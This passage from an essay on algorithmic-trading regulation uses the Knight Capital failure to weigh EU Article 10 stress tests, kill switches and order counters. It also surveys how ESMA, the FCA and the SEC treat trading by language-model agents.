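By a rough calculation, the surge was far larger than an Article 10 test would have simulated. The router normally handled about 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares. If 6.5 billion shares changed hands on an ordinary day, 1% of trading would be about 7.5 million shares every 45 minutes, and the surge was about 53 times that. If the router's busiest 45 minutes in the previous half-year had been four times as busy as normal, the test would have doubled that to eight times the normal rate, less than a sixth of the surge. A market-wide crash would probably raise one firm's traffic by less than this surge did, but it would affect every firm at once.

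A test at double the load might still have revealed that Knight's main risk monitor fell behind at high volumes and showed inaccurate positions. But speeding up the monitor would not have stopped the orders, because it sent no automatic alerts and could not block trades. The person watching it also had to remember the limits.

Other parts of the regulation would have helped more.

| European requirement | Situation at Knight | Likely effect |
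|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The new code worked, and the fault was in old code on a server that the technician missed | Little |
| Limits set before release | Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders automatically | Could have stopped the trading if software enforced the limits |
| Alerts within five seconds | Staff didn't act on 97 automatic e-mails about the error, sent before the market opened | An earlier response |
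| Cancelling all unexecuted orders | Millions of orders had already been filled, and the router kept sending more | Little, unless staff also shut down the router |
| Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions | The router had no such control | Could have stopped the trading within seconds |

The automatic shutdown in Article 15 is the control best suited to Knight's fault. At Knight's average rate of about 1,500 trades a second, a limit of 10,000 repeated trades would have stopped the router after about seven seconds. If losses were proportional to the number of trades, Knight would have lost a little over $1 million. Like the halts that contained Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, this control works regardless of what the trading program does.

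An order counter has to be in the right place, though. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, and a counter there would have registered only 212 orders. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, addressed this risk in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Under the briefing, firms should apply their limits to both the original order and the smaller orders made from it, and check the running total to catch loops.

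A written rule would not have been enough to protect Knight, since American law already required brokers to have controls that block orders above a preset capital limit, and to review those controls regularly. Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case under that rule, according to the SEC (2013). A European self-assessment could fail in the same way if the people who fill it in check only the safeguards they already have.

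### Where language-model agents stand

The regulation does not mention AI, but it applies to AI that determines orders. In a briefing, ESMA recommends that supervisors ask firms how they have accounted for AI in their yearly self-assessments. It also wants firms to consider the risks of signals from generative AI when they set order limits. The briefing is not binding, but it shows what supervisors expect.

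Some of these expectations will be hard to meet with a language model. ESMA advises firms to consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside provider, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change. If a provider updates its model without telling the firm, the firm may not know that its old test no longer applies. Compliance staff should also be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, but a model's own explanation may be inaccurate.

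According to ESMA, a firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for meeting the rules. If one company's algorithm produces an order and another company executes it, the executing company must comply too. Having a person approve each order doesn't remove these duties if software chose the price, size or timing.

The EU's separate AI Act adds little for now. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the act does not class trading as a high-risk use, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

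Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the FCA's version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, contains the same testing duties. The FCA reviewed several firms' algorithmic trading controls in August 2025. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* advises British firms to consider ESMA's briefing as well, since the two supervisors have similar concerns. A British firm that lets a language model place its orders should therefore assume that the testing rules apply.

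The American position is less settled. Several brokerages now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and Robinhood describes these agents as third-party tools that it does not supervise or audit. SEC Chairman Atkins said in May 2026 that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

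That principle is hard to apply when a customer connects one company's agent to another company's brokerage. On 23 June seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about such arrangements. They asked whether a broker keeps all its duties when a customer uses an outside agent, and when the agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked about herding, false information, and whether the SEC had required limits on orders or positions.

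The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, on the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reports that no public reply had appeared by 13 August, but notes that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late or privately. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) suggests the SEC may decide who counts as the adviser case by case, through enforcement that could lead to years of litigation.

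American brokers still have duties in the meantime. The rule that Knight broke also covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's market access. *GenAI*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and restrict their behaviour. But neither the rule nor the advice settles who should test an agent's decisions before a crash. ESMA's approach is a better starting point because the firm that executes the orders cannot pass its duties to a software company by contract.

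### The case for a crude test

Article 10 has practical advantages. Firms can calculate the required load in minutes from their existing records of messages and trades. ESMA considers the message test fairly straightforward, although testing the whole process from order to settlement is harder. A supervisor can check the old peak, the test load and the result without judging a theory of how markets crash. Every firm uses the same multiple, but the resulting loads differ.

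Unlike OFHEO's mortgage model, the required load also updates automatically, because Article 10 bases it on new figures from each firm every year. Publishing the test does little harm, because knowing it in advance does not make a server faster. It also doesn't matter whether the agent recognises the test, as long as it sends the required number of orders.

Similar tests could be useful outside finance. In the illustrative queue for Waymo's blackout, the staff could handle 500 cars. A test with twice as many cars as the largest earlier outage would have revealed the staff shortage if that outage had involved more than 250 cars.

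The main objection is that a firm can pass the test every year and still know nothing about what its agent will do in a crash. The name "stress test" may lead customers and directors to believe that the firm does know. Firms also have little reason to exceed a legal minimum that they can meet cheaply, and that minimum falls after each calm half-year.

This is a good argument for adding to Article 10, but not for abolishing it. Regulators could base the test load on the busiest minute of the previous five years, which would remove most of the effect of a calm half-year at little extra cost. They could also require firms to run each agent through a prescribed market fall many times and report how much it sold. That would test the agent's decisions but be harder to enforce, because supervisors would have to defend their choice of scenario and keep it secret.
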